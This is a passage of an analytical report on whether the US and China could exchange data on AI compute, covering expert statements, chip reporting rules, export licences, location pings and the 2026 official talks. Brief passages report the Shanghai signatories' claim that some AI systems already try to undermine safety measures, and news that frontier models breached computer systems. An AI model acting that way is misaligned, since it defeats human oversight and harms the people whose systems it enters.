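None of these proposals amounts to a register of clusters. A company with 100,000 chips could answer users' questions all year, or train many models just below the compute threshold, without having to register any runs. The 2023 recommendation to monitor data centers would have covered those chips, but the Beijing statement did not repeat it.

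### Registering at home and disclosing abroad

The first two statements call for companies to inform their own government, and the Beijing text says the purpose is to give governments visibility into the most advanced AI "in their borders". Neither calls for the United States and China to share compute data with each other, although people who want such sharing sometimes cite these statements as evidence that experts on both sides already support it.

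If both countries adopted the Beijing recommendation in full, companies in each would register their large training runs with their own government. Each government would then have a reliable list of large runs at home but would know no more about the other country's runs than before, so neither country would have moved on the disclosure scale.

Domestic registration would still be useful preparation for an exchange, because private companies own most of the clusters and a government can't share figures it doesn't have. If both countries used the same threshold and units, exchanging data from their registers would be mostly a political decision. But registration could also make an exchange harder. Companies are likely to ask for confidentiality before they give a regulator details of unreleased models, and a regulator that has promised it has a good excuse to refuse a foreign request.

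The Beijing statement also called for multilateral institutions and agreements to govern the development of AGI, with ways to enforce the red lines. It proposed giving countries access to global markets only if an international audit found that their domestic rules met global standards. This is roughly similar to how the International Civil Aviation Organization audits governments' supervision of their airlines but leaves the airlines to those governments. An auditor of AI rules could check that China had a register, a competent office and penalties for companies that failed to report. But to check whether the register was complete, the auditor would have to see some of the entries, and the statement does not specify whether a government would have to show them.

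### Declarations of training runs in Venice

The third statement, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), came six months later and went further than the first two. Two of its passages are relevant to disclosure abroad.

In one, the signatories proposed agreements under which national AI safety authorities would commit to "model registration and disclosures", incident reporting, contingency plans and tripwires (conditions set in advance that trigger a response). An international body would ensure that states adopted a minimum set of these measures. It is not clear who would disclose what to whom. The passage could mean that developers would report to their own authority under rules shared by all countries, which would be the Beijing proposal with an international supervisor added.

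The other passage is clearer. The signatories wanted governments and philanthropists to fund verification research, at first so that states could check AI developers' claims about their own safety tests. They wrote that the same methods might in future let states check each other's claims, including "declarations of significant training runs". One state would then be declaring something about compute and another would be checking it, which would be the fifth and sixth steps on the disclosure scale.

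The statement is still a weak endorsement of declaring training runs. The signatories listed such declarations as something that research might one day make checkable, with "may" and "in the future" in the same sentence, but did not ask any state to make them. The statement also leaves out chip totals and the locations of clusters, so a state could follow it exactly and report a large training run without disclosing the rest of its hardware.

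The scientists may have had good reason to start with verification. Satellites could count Soviet missile launchers, but they can't measure how many operations were used to train a model. The Venice signatories suggested independent audits, software that records what an AI system did, and mechanisms built into AI chips. They wanted the research funds to grow to a significant fraction of global spending on AI research and development, which suggests they did not expect a quick solution.

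### Shanghai and London

The Shanghai Consensus, a statement of July 2025, is about AI systems that deceive people and escape human control. According to the organisers' summary, the signatories called for thorough safety testing by developers, research on systems that are safe by design, and "Global Verifiable Red Lines" for things AI must never do, with an international body to coordinate standards and verification. Neither this summary nor Concordia AI's account mentions data centers, chips or compute thresholds. Concordia found that much of the statement repeated earlier ones and that the signatories had become more alarmed, since they wrote that some existing systems already tried to undermine safety measures.

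"Verifiable" here means that an outsider could check how a model behaves. Chinese scholars outside IDAIS have also written about this kind of verification. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong Ting wants scientists from China, the United States and elsewhere to develop independent checks that would not expose model weights or trade secrets.

A country could learn a lot about another's models from such checks without learning anything about its chips, but inspectors can test only the models they know about. A government that suspected its rival of training a dangerous model in secret would want to know where the rival's large clusters were and what they were being used for. Red lines that covered secret models would therefore raise the question of compute data again, even if the Shanghai signatories left it for later.

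In London, the scientists turned to attacks by people with no connection to a government. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports a warning that, within a year, people with minimal technical skill would be able to carry out some cyberattacks that only states could manage before. The signatories expected biological misuse to follow soon after. They asked states to treat both as a common threat, protect critical infrastructure and strengthen the safeguards on frontier models. Tsinghua's summary does not mention compute, which is unsurprising because a criminal needs few chips to misuse a finished model, and a count of national clusters would do little to help find him.

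### The digital economy texts of 2024 and 2025

The US–China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy covers trade as well as safety, and its recommendations about hardware are quite different. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations runs it with the China-U.S. Green Fund, an investment fund. Dennis Blair, a former US director of national intelligence, led the American side in 2024 and 2025, and Xu Lin, the fund's chairman, led the Chinese side. One Chinese delegate in 2024 was a serving official of Beijing's city government, so that round was closer to Track 1.5 than its name implies.

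In October 2024, the participants recommended that official negotiators consider relaxing export controls on advanced chips and computing for civil use, through "controlled access and end-use checks". An end-use check is a visit or an inquiry to confirm that a buyer is using the goods as promised. Such checks would have given the American government information about some Chinese compute, for example that a particular hospital group had 2,000 chips in a particular building. The information would have gone only from China to the United States, and it would have left out Chinese-made and smuggled chips, so it could not have provided a national total.

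This was a kind of exchange in which China would give up some secrecy to get chips. It was more practical than anything in the IDAIS statements, partly because each shipment would have been a separate small deal. A buyer that refused a check would not have received the next shipment.

The October 2025 text does not contain the phrase. The participants asked instead for "assessments and permits" for chips whose uses do not affect national security, and for a joint technical body to clarify when exporters need a license. In a recommendation covering both semiconductors and rare earths, they also suggested using technology to trace supply chains. Tracing could in principle show where chips end up, but they presented it as a way to speed up trade and cut companies' costs.

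The 2025 text is more ambitious on AI. The 2024 participants wanted the official AI talks to continue and to take up subjects such as watermarks for AI-generated images. They also wanted China to set up an AI safety institute and join the international network of such institutes. The 2025 participants made three recommendations that deal more directly with dangerous AI.

- The two governments should start talks on AI safety and security, with a focus on "interoperable evaluation and testing methods". The aim was for each country to be able to make sense of the other's test results without adopting the same standards. Even this would take work, because the Chinese word *anquan* covers both "safety" and "security".
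- Leading AI companies and safety experts should hold a high-level dialogue on loss of control, protected from the ups and downs of relations between the two countries.
- Neither country should carry out cyberattacks on the other's AI data centers or critical infrastructure.

None of these proposals requires either government to reveal how many chips it has or where they are. Interoperable tests would produce information about models. The dialogue on loss of control might well touch on training runs, since the companies would attend, but the participants did not suggest that anyone bring figures.

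The norm against cyberattacks is the most interesting for compute data, because a promise not to attack certain places tends to raise the question of which places are covered. India and Pakistan promised in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and since 1992 they have exchanged lists of those installations every January. A similar agreement on AI data centers could lead the United States and China to exchange addresses, and each would have a reason to list its sites because unlisted ones would not be protected.

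The 2025 participants did not propose lists, and their norm could work without them, since hackers who break into a data center usually know what it is. Another weakness of the comparison is that India and Pakistan can each leave a site off the list without much fear of being found out, and a government that wanted to hide a cluster could also leave it off.

The 2024 text made a related recommendation that was in one way stricter than the 2025 norm. The participants wanted official negotiators to consider a "zero option", under which neither country would plant malware in the other's critical digital infrastructure. They argued that a complete ban is easier to verify than a partial limit and gave the Cold War treaty on intermediate-range missiles as an example. Under a complete ban, one piece of hidden malware proves a violation. The 2025 norm mentions only attacks, so a government could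 plant malware in a data center, leave it dormant and claim to have kept its promise.

### Whether officials took up any of it

On the second day of the 2024 meeting in Beijing, the scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organisers. The Shanghai participants also met senior officials. In *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), Ya-Qin Zhang said that many governments, including China's, had used IDAIS statements as a reference when writing policies and regulations. China may have used the statements in writing rules for Chinese companies, but that would not show that it had raised the proposals with the United States.

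ITU writes that unofficial statements such as those from Ditchley Park and Beijing have informed later official negotiations. But none of the readouts from Woodside, Geneva and Lima mentions registration, thresholds or data centers, which suggests that what the statements said about compute had little influence.

Broader recommendations have had more success. In October 2025, the digital economy participants called official contacts inadequate, wanted unofficial talks formally linked to official ones in 2026, and saw some urgency in agreeing on a framework for government talks about AI. AI was a major topic when Xi visited the White House in September 2026, and the two governments agreed to set up a dialogue (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI*). No single group can be credited with this, because many people had asked for official talks by then.

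The incident channel also resembles what the experts had proposed. The Ditchley Park signatories wanted governments to track AI incidents, and the Venice signatories wanted an international system for reporting them. In July 2025, Concordia AI, the Carnegie Endowment, two Tsinghua institutes and two Oxford groups held a workshop in Shanghai on early warning and crisis coordination for advanced AI. The governments could have taken the idea from any of these or from existing military hotlines. The channel requires much less of them than a declaration of compute would.

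### How much to read into silence

The digital economy participants discussed semiconductors, data centers and AI safety in both years but never recommended that the two governments exchange compute data. Because the discussions were off the record, the published texts can't show whether one side, perhaps the Chinese, refused such a proposal, whether nobody raised the idea, or whether everyone liked it but thought it premature.

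Consensus also filters out proposals that most people in the room support. Suppose, as a simplification, that each of the 21 delegates in 2024 had a 95% chance of accepting a given recommendation, independently of the others, and that a single objection was enough to remove it. The chance that it would survive is

0.95²¹ ≈ 0.34

A proposal with overwhelming support would be dropped about two times in three. Real delegates influence each other and often reword a sentence to save it, so the true survival rate could be much higher. Even so, a missing recommendation is poor evidence of broad opposition.

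The omission is probably meaningful in this case, because the groups covered so many related topics. The 2025 Chinese delegation included the executive secretary of the country's semiconductor industry association and the dean of Peking University's school of integrated circuits, so ignorance of chips can't explain it. Both sides also had delegates with a reason to object to sharing compute data. A Chinese chip total might have exposed smuggling, and the American side included an executive from a technology industry association whose members may not have wanted the US government to give China details of their clusters.

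The silence is weaker evidence of a general Chinese refusal to discuss the subject. In Venice, a year before the digital economy participants met in Beijing, a former Chinese vice foreign minister and the chief scientist of a leading Chinese AI company signed a statement that looked ahead to states declaring their large training runs to each other. They were speaking for themselves about a distant future, and they gave up much less by endorsing the idea than their government would by making an actual declaration.

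## How each government gathers compute data on its own, 2023 to 2026

Ten days after the scientists at Ditchley Park recommended that governments monitor large data centers, President Biden ordered American companies to report theirs. President Trump revoked the order before the reporting system was complete. The US government now has clearer rules for finding out who rents American chips abroad, in Malaysia for example, than for finding out how many chips a company has in the United States. Unlike the US government, China's government publishes a national total for computing power, but it publishes very little about individual sites.

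### The American reporting rules and their repeal

Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 created two reporting duties, which the Commerce Department later summarised in the Federal Register (2024). Companies developing or planning to develop the most powerful general-purpose models had to report on their training runs, who held the models' weights, how the weights were protected and what safety tests had found. Anyone who acquired or owned a large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power. Together, the two duties covered most of the five entries in a full declaration, but they left out power supply and required a figure for total computing power instead of the number and type of chips.

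Until the department set its own thresholds, a model counted if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological data. A cluster counted if its machines shared one data center, had network links of over 100 gigabits per second and could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second. The order also required the department to propose rules for foreign customers of American cloud companies. As printed in the Federal Register (2023), the order would have made these companies report any foreigner who used their machines for a training run above 10²⁶ operations on a cluster of that size.

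The cluster threshold was equivalent to about 100,000 H100s, so many clusters fell below it. A company with two separate sites of 60,000 H100s each would not have had to report either as a cluster, though it would have had to report a model trained on them with more than 10²⁶ operations.

On 26 January 2024, 88 days after the order, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as likely developers of such models. In September it proposed turning the survey into a quarterly report that would also cover plans for the next six months. A company that fell below the thresholds would have had to keep filing until it had reported no changes for seven quarters. Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* notes that the proposal raised the minimum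 network speed for a cluster to 300 gigabits per second.

BIS promised to keep the reports confidential under the Defense Production Act, which lets a president demand records from industry. The act forbids disclosure of such records unless the president finds that withholding them would be contrary to the interest of the national defense. A president could therefore have given the figures to China only after making that finding, which would have been hard to justify to Congress.

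Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before BIS had finalized its rule. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in a database of AI laws, marks the order as defunct. BIS presumably still has the survey answers, but the industry has bought far more hardware since the survey.

No federal rule on the public record has replaced the cluster reports. SB 53, a California law signed in September 2025, uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations to decide which developers it covers. Those developers must publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state, but the law does not require them to list their clusters.

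The US government could probably collect the figures again quite quickly. BIS went from the order to a survey in less than three months, and negotiators would likely take longer than that to agree on what a declaration should contain.

### What China plans, counts and publishes

Chinese planners treat computing power as infrastructure, like railways or the power grid. In February 2022 the government finished approving eight national computing hubs and ten data center clusters for a programme called Eastern Data, Western Computing, which moves computing work from crowded coastal cities to inland provinces with cheaper electricity.

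The locations of these clusters are public, but the planners use *jiqun* ("cluster"), the word that caused trouble in the Brookings–Tsinghua glossaries, to mean an area with many data centers. If the two governments agreed to list their clusters without defining the word, China could truthfully provide only the names of ten such areas.

In October 2023 China's industry ministry and five other bodies set a national target of more than 300 exaflops by 2025. One exaflop is 10¹⁸ operations per second. The official count was 230 exaflops at the end of 2023 and 280 a year later, including about 90 for AI. In mid-2025 the ministry reported 788 exaflops for AI alone.

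The published totals for China's AI computing power rose almost ninefold in six months, but its hardware did not grow that much. The earlier figures almost certainly assume 32-bit arithmetic and the later one 16-bit, in which AI chips are many times faster. Anyone who compared the totals without noticing this would think China was racing ahead. A declaration that gave only operations per second could cause the same false alarm.

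At 16 bits, the mid-2025 figure is equivalent to

788 × 10¹⁸ / 10¹⁵ = 788,000 H100s

This is the kind of national total that the Soviet Union refused to publish for its missiles during SALT I, although it is much less precise than a missile count. It includes chips at small or idle sites that could not easily be used together on one model, and presumably excludes those that Chinese companies rent abroad. The ministry gave no breakdown by chip type or owner, so readers can't tell how many of the chips are American.

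Officials have ways of finding out more. Companies that sell data center services need a telecoms licence from the industry ministry. Under rules from 2023, a construction project that will use at least 5 million kilowatt-hours of electricity a year needs an energy review. Spread evenly over the year, that is

5,000,000 kWh / 8,760 hours ≈ 570 kW

or enough for about 570 H100s. The review therefore reaches smaller sites than the 1 MW registry that Scher and Thiergart described. In May 2025 the ministry also announced a plan to give computing resources standard identifiers, mainly so that customers could find and use spare capacity anywhere in the country.

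Chinese officials created these systems to save energy, license businesses and reduce waste, not to track training runs. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require many companies that offer it to the public to register their algorithms and pass a security assessment. The rules set no compute threshold and exempt models not offered to the public, so a developer could train a very large model for its own use without filing anything under them.

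Beijing could therefore probably compile a good list of its large sites, with their operators and power supplies. An accurate list of chips would be harder, because companies that had bought smuggled chips would be reluctant to report them.

### Export licences as a source of data

The United States has several ways of learning about Chinese compute without China's agreement. An American company that wants to sell advanced chips to China has to apply to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for a licence and name the buyer, the quantity and the intended use. Exporters also need a licence if the buyer is outside China but has its headquarters or parent company there (BIS, 2026).

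The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used to presume that it would refuse licences for exports to China of NVIDIA's H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. It has judged applications case by case since January 2026, under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). By May it had reportedly approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026).

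If all ten buyers had used their full allowance, American officials would have known the first owners of 750,000 chips. The H200 calculates about as fast as the H100, so the chips' combined computing power would have nearly matched China's official total for mid-2025. But NVIDIA had delivered none of them by late May. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders" in November.

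The licence conditions were part of the problem, because they required the chips to pass through the United States for testing on their way to China. Fudan says this heightened Chinese concerns about tampering and backdoors (hidden ways into a device). China was also building its own supply. Fudan estimates that Chinese-made chips made up more than 41% of the country's shipments in 2025, and the United States learns nothing about those chips from its licences.

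### How a location check works

A licence records where a chip is supposed to go, and officials can check where it went by visiting companies in person. In June 2025, Commerce Department agents and Singapore police checked the premises of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspect of diverting NVIDIA chips to China. By then, BIS had been investigating for about a year and had asked NVIDIA for its sales records, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026). Singapore's government has also investigated whether someone made false declarations about servers that went to Malaysia and perhaps on to another country.

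Visits take a lot of work, so American lawmakers have looked for a way to check chips remotely. A bill called the Chip Security Act would accept inspections, statements by companies or location signals known as pings. A ping-based check could work like this:

1. The manufacturer puts a different secret key inside each chip and keeps a list of matching public keys, which can confirm a signature but not forge one.
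2. The exporter records the chip's approved address.
3. A server at a known location near that address sends the chip a random number and starts a timer.
4. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back. Nobody can prepare the reply in advance, because the number is new each time.
5. The server stops the timer, checks the signature and calculates the greatest distance from which the reply could have come.
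6. Servers in other places repeat the test, and the chip must be within range of all of them.

The calculation in the fifth step relies on the speed of light, about 300 kilometers per millisecond. Suppose that a server in Singapore gets a reply after 3 milliseconds. The signal had to travel both ways, so the chip is at most

300 × 3 / 2 = 450 km

away. The Chinese mainland is more than 2,000 kilometers from Singapore, and a reply from there would take over 13 milliseconds. The chip is therefore not in China.

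A slow reply proves much less, because the network may be busy. A missing reply may mean the owner has unplugged the chip, but it still gives inspectors a reason to visit. The obvious way to cheat is to copy the secret key out of a chip in Shenzhen and give it to an ordinary computer near Singapore, which answers in the chip's place. How hard this is depends on how well the manufacturer has protected the key.

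Each chip responds to pings separately, so regular pings would also let the server operator count the participating chips and learn their type and rough location. The operator would not learn who was renting the chips or what they were being used to train.

When the bill's sponsors introduced it in May 2025, they said the technology to track chips already existed. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, recalled NVIDIA's staff reacting in private with "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put it in writing.

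By mid-November 2026 the Chip Security Act had passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee but was not law. Congress was considering adding it and two other chip-security bills to the annual defense bill, and observers expected the final text in December. Under the committee's version, the Commerce Department would have up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism on exported chips, and could choose which one. Rehman (2026), a blogger with no legal background, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the inspections need only be "periodic". An owner who knows the date can move chips in or out before the inspectors arrive.

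### The H20 dispute

Chinese officials reacted to chip tracking well before it became American law. NVIDIA had designed the H20 chip for China, making it slow enough to comply with the export rules of the time. The US government blocked the chip in April 2025 and reversed that decision in July. On 31 July, about two weeks after the reversal, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20 and provide supporting documents.

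The regulator published no technical evidence. It cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips, and said American AI experts had described NVIDIA's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature. NVIDIA replied that its chips had no backdoors for remote access or control. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, publicly argued that chips should not have a built-in "kill switch" because hackers would eventually find and use it.

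The Chinese complaint combined location tracking with remote access and remote shutdown, which are much more dangerous to a chip's owner. A ping only requires the chip to reply to a message, but the owner would have to trust that the software did nothing else and that a later update would not add a way to switch the chip off. Reber similarly distinguished optional features under the user's control from backdoors in the hardware.

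China's suspicion that Americans were tracking chips was partly justified. In August 2025 Reuters reported that American authorities had secretly put location trackers in some shipments of AI servers that they thought might end up in China. This showed that American officials were willing to track hardware without telling the buyer, but the trackers were separate devices, so their use did not show that the H20 had a backdoor.

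Beijing also had a commercial motive. Reuters reported that Chinese officials had asked companies, including Tencent and ByteDance, why they were buying H20s when they could buy Chinese chips. A security scare about American chips helped the effort to get companies to buy Chinese ones, whether or not the regulator believed what it had heard about the H20.

### The restrictions of November 2026

For years Chinese companies could rent American chips that they were not allowed to buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) held in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, a rule BIS announced on 16 November 2026, leaves that position partly in place but makes it far less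 useful to Chinese companies.

An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data center that it knows will provide "significant" computing power to companies with a headquarters or parent in China, Macau or several other countries. The data center's owner needs one too if it starts serving such customers later. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. For an H100 without sparsity:

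989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

The BIS threshold is less than a hundredth of the one for American clusters in the 2023 order. At 40% utilisation, 760 H100s would need about ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. BIS also adds up the capacity of "linked data centers" that share work over a network, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by splitting a cluster between two buildings, as the 2023 order would have allowed.

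Much of the rule's value as a source of information comes from the customer checks. Data centers must find out whether a customer has Chinese owners, even indirect ones, and Tang reports that data centers serving companies from the restricted countries must identify their end users. Operators who were already renting out this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days from 19 November, when the rule took effect, to get a licence. BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts on social media. Somebody presumably has to establish what the chips are doing for the exemption to apply, which would reveal more than a chip count does.

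BIS now also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because it sees a high risk that chips sent there will end up elsewhere. Companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter files reports. The American government will therefore receive reports on chips that American companies install in Malaysia, although it does not require reports on the same chips in Texas.

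China's Foreign Ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which Beijing may also have noticed. Treasury Secretary Bessent had been the leading American voice on AI talks with China that May. Even though export controls were off the agenda of those talks, Chinese officials would have reason to wonder where any figures they gave him might go.

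### A tool of enforcement or a basis for agreement

American tracking may be leading Chinese officials to believe that the United States collects compute data in order to take chips away. The United States has cut off suppliers and written stricter rules using what it learned about China's access to chips. A Chinese company that reveals its hardware gets nothing in return and may lose its next shipment, so it has a strong reason to hide what it has or to buy Chinese chips, which American officials can't track through licences or pings. The Cyberspace Administration's use of a proposed American law against NVIDIA fits this view well. If this view is right, every new control makes a voluntary declaration less likely.

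But an agreement on compute would also need many of the methods that the United States is now developing. Negotiators would have to choose a unit for comparing different chips and decide when two sites count as one cluster, and the November rule contains a working answer to both questions. They would also have to identify the real user of a rented machine, which the rule requires companies to attempt, and find chips that had moved, which pings might help with. The United States similarly first used satellites to spy on the Soviet Union and later used them to verify the SALT agreements.

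The satellite comparison is imperfect because American officials who find a diverted chip will try to stop the next delivery, whereas photographing a missile silo did not deprive the Soviet Union of the missile. The methods are also largely untested for this purpose. The Chip Security Act was still a bill in November, and the rule on rented compute had been in force for little more than two weeks by early December.

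China is very unlikely to accept the present arrangements in an agreement, because American companies and officials would control the keys, the servers and the results. Both governments would need to run servers and inspect the software, and Chinese-made chips would have to respond to pings too. The timing test would work equally well on a cluster in Texas, but American law does not currently provide for testing there, and companies that object to tracking exported chips would probably also object to China pinging chips in the United States.

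So far there is better evidence for the damage than for the benefit. China has protested repeatedly, and nobody has publicly shown that an American tracking method would satisfy both governments. The damage is easy to overstate, though, because Beijing was reluctant to publish military figures long before anyone proposed tracking chips. The November rule also did not stop the two countries from dealing with each other on other matters. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on the day it took effect and, by Bessent's account, agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

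## The official talks of 2026

After the Geneva meeting of May 2024, the two governments held no formal talks on the risks of AI for two years, apart from the contacts that led to the nuclear statement. By early 2026, well-connected Chinese experts were publicly asking them to resume. In January, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research body, called for reviving the official dialogue at the World Economic Forum in Davos. In February, Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister who had signed three of the IDAIS statements, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, an issue of Concordia AI's newsletter, records both appeals.

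Anthropic's Mythos model, which had alarmed American officials that spring, also worried Chinese analysts. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, one of the country's oldest foreign policy think tanks, cited Mythos as an example of how quickly AI was advancing. It warned that losing control of AI could cause nuclear, biological or financial trouble. In Geneva, the Chinese delegation had reportedly treated such worries as almost theoretical.

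### The Beijing summit in May

President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. China's Foreign Ministry announced that he and President Xi had held a "constructive exchange" on AI and agreed to set up a dialogue between the two governments, but it did not say what the dialogue would cover. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said talks on "AI protocols" would aim to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors, which include terrorists and criminal hackers. He ranked the talks with trade and investment as the visit's three most important achievements.

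Bessent's aim is obviously attractive because neither government wants criminals to have a model that can break into banks. But it would burden China more, because Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their best models for anyone to download. Cai Cuihong, who studies AI governance at Fudan University, warned during the visit that AI security "should not become an all-purpose justification" for restricting things like open-source models and cloud services. China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, seemed to want a broader conversation. He said before the summit that the two countries should engage in a "race to the top" on safety.

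Officials in a dialogue about terrorists also have little reason to discuss large clusters, because terrorists don't have them. To keep a dangerous model away from terrorists, a government has to control who can copy the model's weights and who can use the model.

Some Chinese experts made proposals that were closer to what the governments later agreed to. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua's CISS thought a broad framework for cooperation was unrealistic and preferred narrow subjects. She suggested technical exchanges on safety testing and a way to communicate about AI incidents, because one country might mistake a malfunction in the other's AI for a deliberate attack. By November, both ideas were on the American agenda.

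Cai's main condition was reciprocity. She favoured swapping incident reports and testing methods, but said China would not accept being "folded passively" into rules that the United States had written alone. A one-sided American request for details of Chinese clusters would fail that condition, whatever its purpose.

The presidents' conversation in Beijing counts as an exchange of views, the first step on the disclosure scale. They also agreed to set up a dialogue, but promised only further exchanges of views.

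### Distillation and other quarrels over the summer

Bessent expected the talks to begin within four to eight weeks, roughly between mid-June and mid-July. China had not confirmed that timetable, and the first session took place on 20 September, 128 days after the summit ended.

In July, former American officials argued that the talks would serve US security by giving Washington insight into China's AI advances, risks and vulnerabilities (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). This was a sensible argument to make to sceptics in Washington, but Chinese officials could read it too, and it gave them a reason to say very little.

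On 30 July Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, called China's vice premier, He Lifeng, to prepare for a visit by Xi. Bessent said he expected China to keep its promises on rare earths and American farm products, while He Lifeng expressed "serious concern" about recent American measures, according to TTNews (2026). Axios' *Bessent sets stage for Xi visit in high-level China talk* (2026) quotes a source familiar with the talks who accused China of creating new risks for American companies and said further escalation would "have consequences".

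The two governments were also arguing about distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model a large number of questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. In talks that July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, Reuters (2026) reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. They had a point, because many developers use it and it is not in itself illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using it to build competing models.

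On 8 September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). One American official told Reuters that the US government considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

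The dispute matters for compute data because distillation takes so little compute. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter (one of the numbers that make up a model) for each token, or fragment of text. Suppose that a company trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens of a rival's answers:

6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹⁰ = 6 × 10²¹ operations

A thousand H100s at 40% utilisation perform 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, so they would finish in 15,000 seconds, or a little over four hours. The company still has to train its own model normally first, which takes far more compute, and copying answers may not transfer everything the stronger model can do. But a declaration of large training runs would leave out those four hours of computing. If the American official was right about distillation, China's chip total would be a poorer guide to the strength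 of its models than Washington might hope.

Most of the evidence about who distilled which models is in American companies' customer records. The two governments could argue about distillation without each other's chip figures, and the dispute gave them no reason to ask for those figures.

### Which agencies should lead

The May announcements did not settle who would take part in the dialogue. Diplomats and security officials had led the Geneva talks, but in 2026 the Treasury led for the United States. Its main counterpart was the economic team under He, although China's Foreign Ministry had announced the dialogue.

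The arrangement had some practical advantages. Bessent and He had met regularly for a year and a half to discuss tariffs, rare earths and TikTok, so they could add AI to a meeting that was going to happen anyway. They were also much more senior than the co-chairs in Geneva and presumably better able to get a decision from their presidents.

The Treasury is an unlikely place to find people who know how to test AI models, and discussing AI in the same meetings as soybeans meant that a dispute over soybeans could delay the AI talks. The governments moved the AI talks into the economic channel, although Kimmel wants the two kept separate.

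The Treasury also had to speak for other departments that did not necessarily agree with it. Bessent had spoken openly about his department's differences with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over chip restrictions. In November, according to AsiaOne, he played them down and said everyone was committed to following Trump's instructions. A Chinese negotiator asking what the United States would accept on chips could still have heard different answers from the two departments.

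### AI within the New York trade talks

Bessent and He met in New York on Sunday 20 September, three days before Xi's state visit began. eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China as officials set stage* (2026) reports that economic officials from the two countries discussed a communication channel for AI concerns. The Chinese account, in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), describes "candid, in-depth and constructive exchanges" within consultations on the economy and trade.

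The channel was the American side's main request. Bessent focused on it that weekend, according to Berkowitz, and American officials announced plans for an incident line before the presidents met. They had new reasons to want one. Al-Sayed's *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (2026) describes a stream of news reports since July that frontier models had breached computer systems, sometimes months before anyone outside the company knew. Anthropic had also called for slowing progress on the most advanced AI, and the heads of other AI companies had agreed.

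Export controls were reportedly off the agenda. They had dominated much of the Geneva talks, so leaving them out probably made a small agreement easier to reach. It also removed the one subject that would naturally have led to questions about how many chips each country had. Without it, neither side would have had a reason to discuss how bad China's chip shortage was.

The New York talks therefore reached the first step on the scale again. But unlike the Geneva delegations, the officials left with a specific proposal for their presidents.

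### The Washington summit

Xi was in the United States from 23 to 25 September. On the last day of the visit, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. Greer, the trade representative, reportedly said that there were no specific new developments on AI. He may have meant that the dialogue and the incident line were not new, since the presidents had agreed on the dialogue in May and American officials had already announced the line.

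Late that night, the White House published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). It announced a US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue, which would "exchange views on risks and benefits", and a bilateral communication channel for incidents. China published its own list of results on 26 September in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), where AI is the seventh of eight items.

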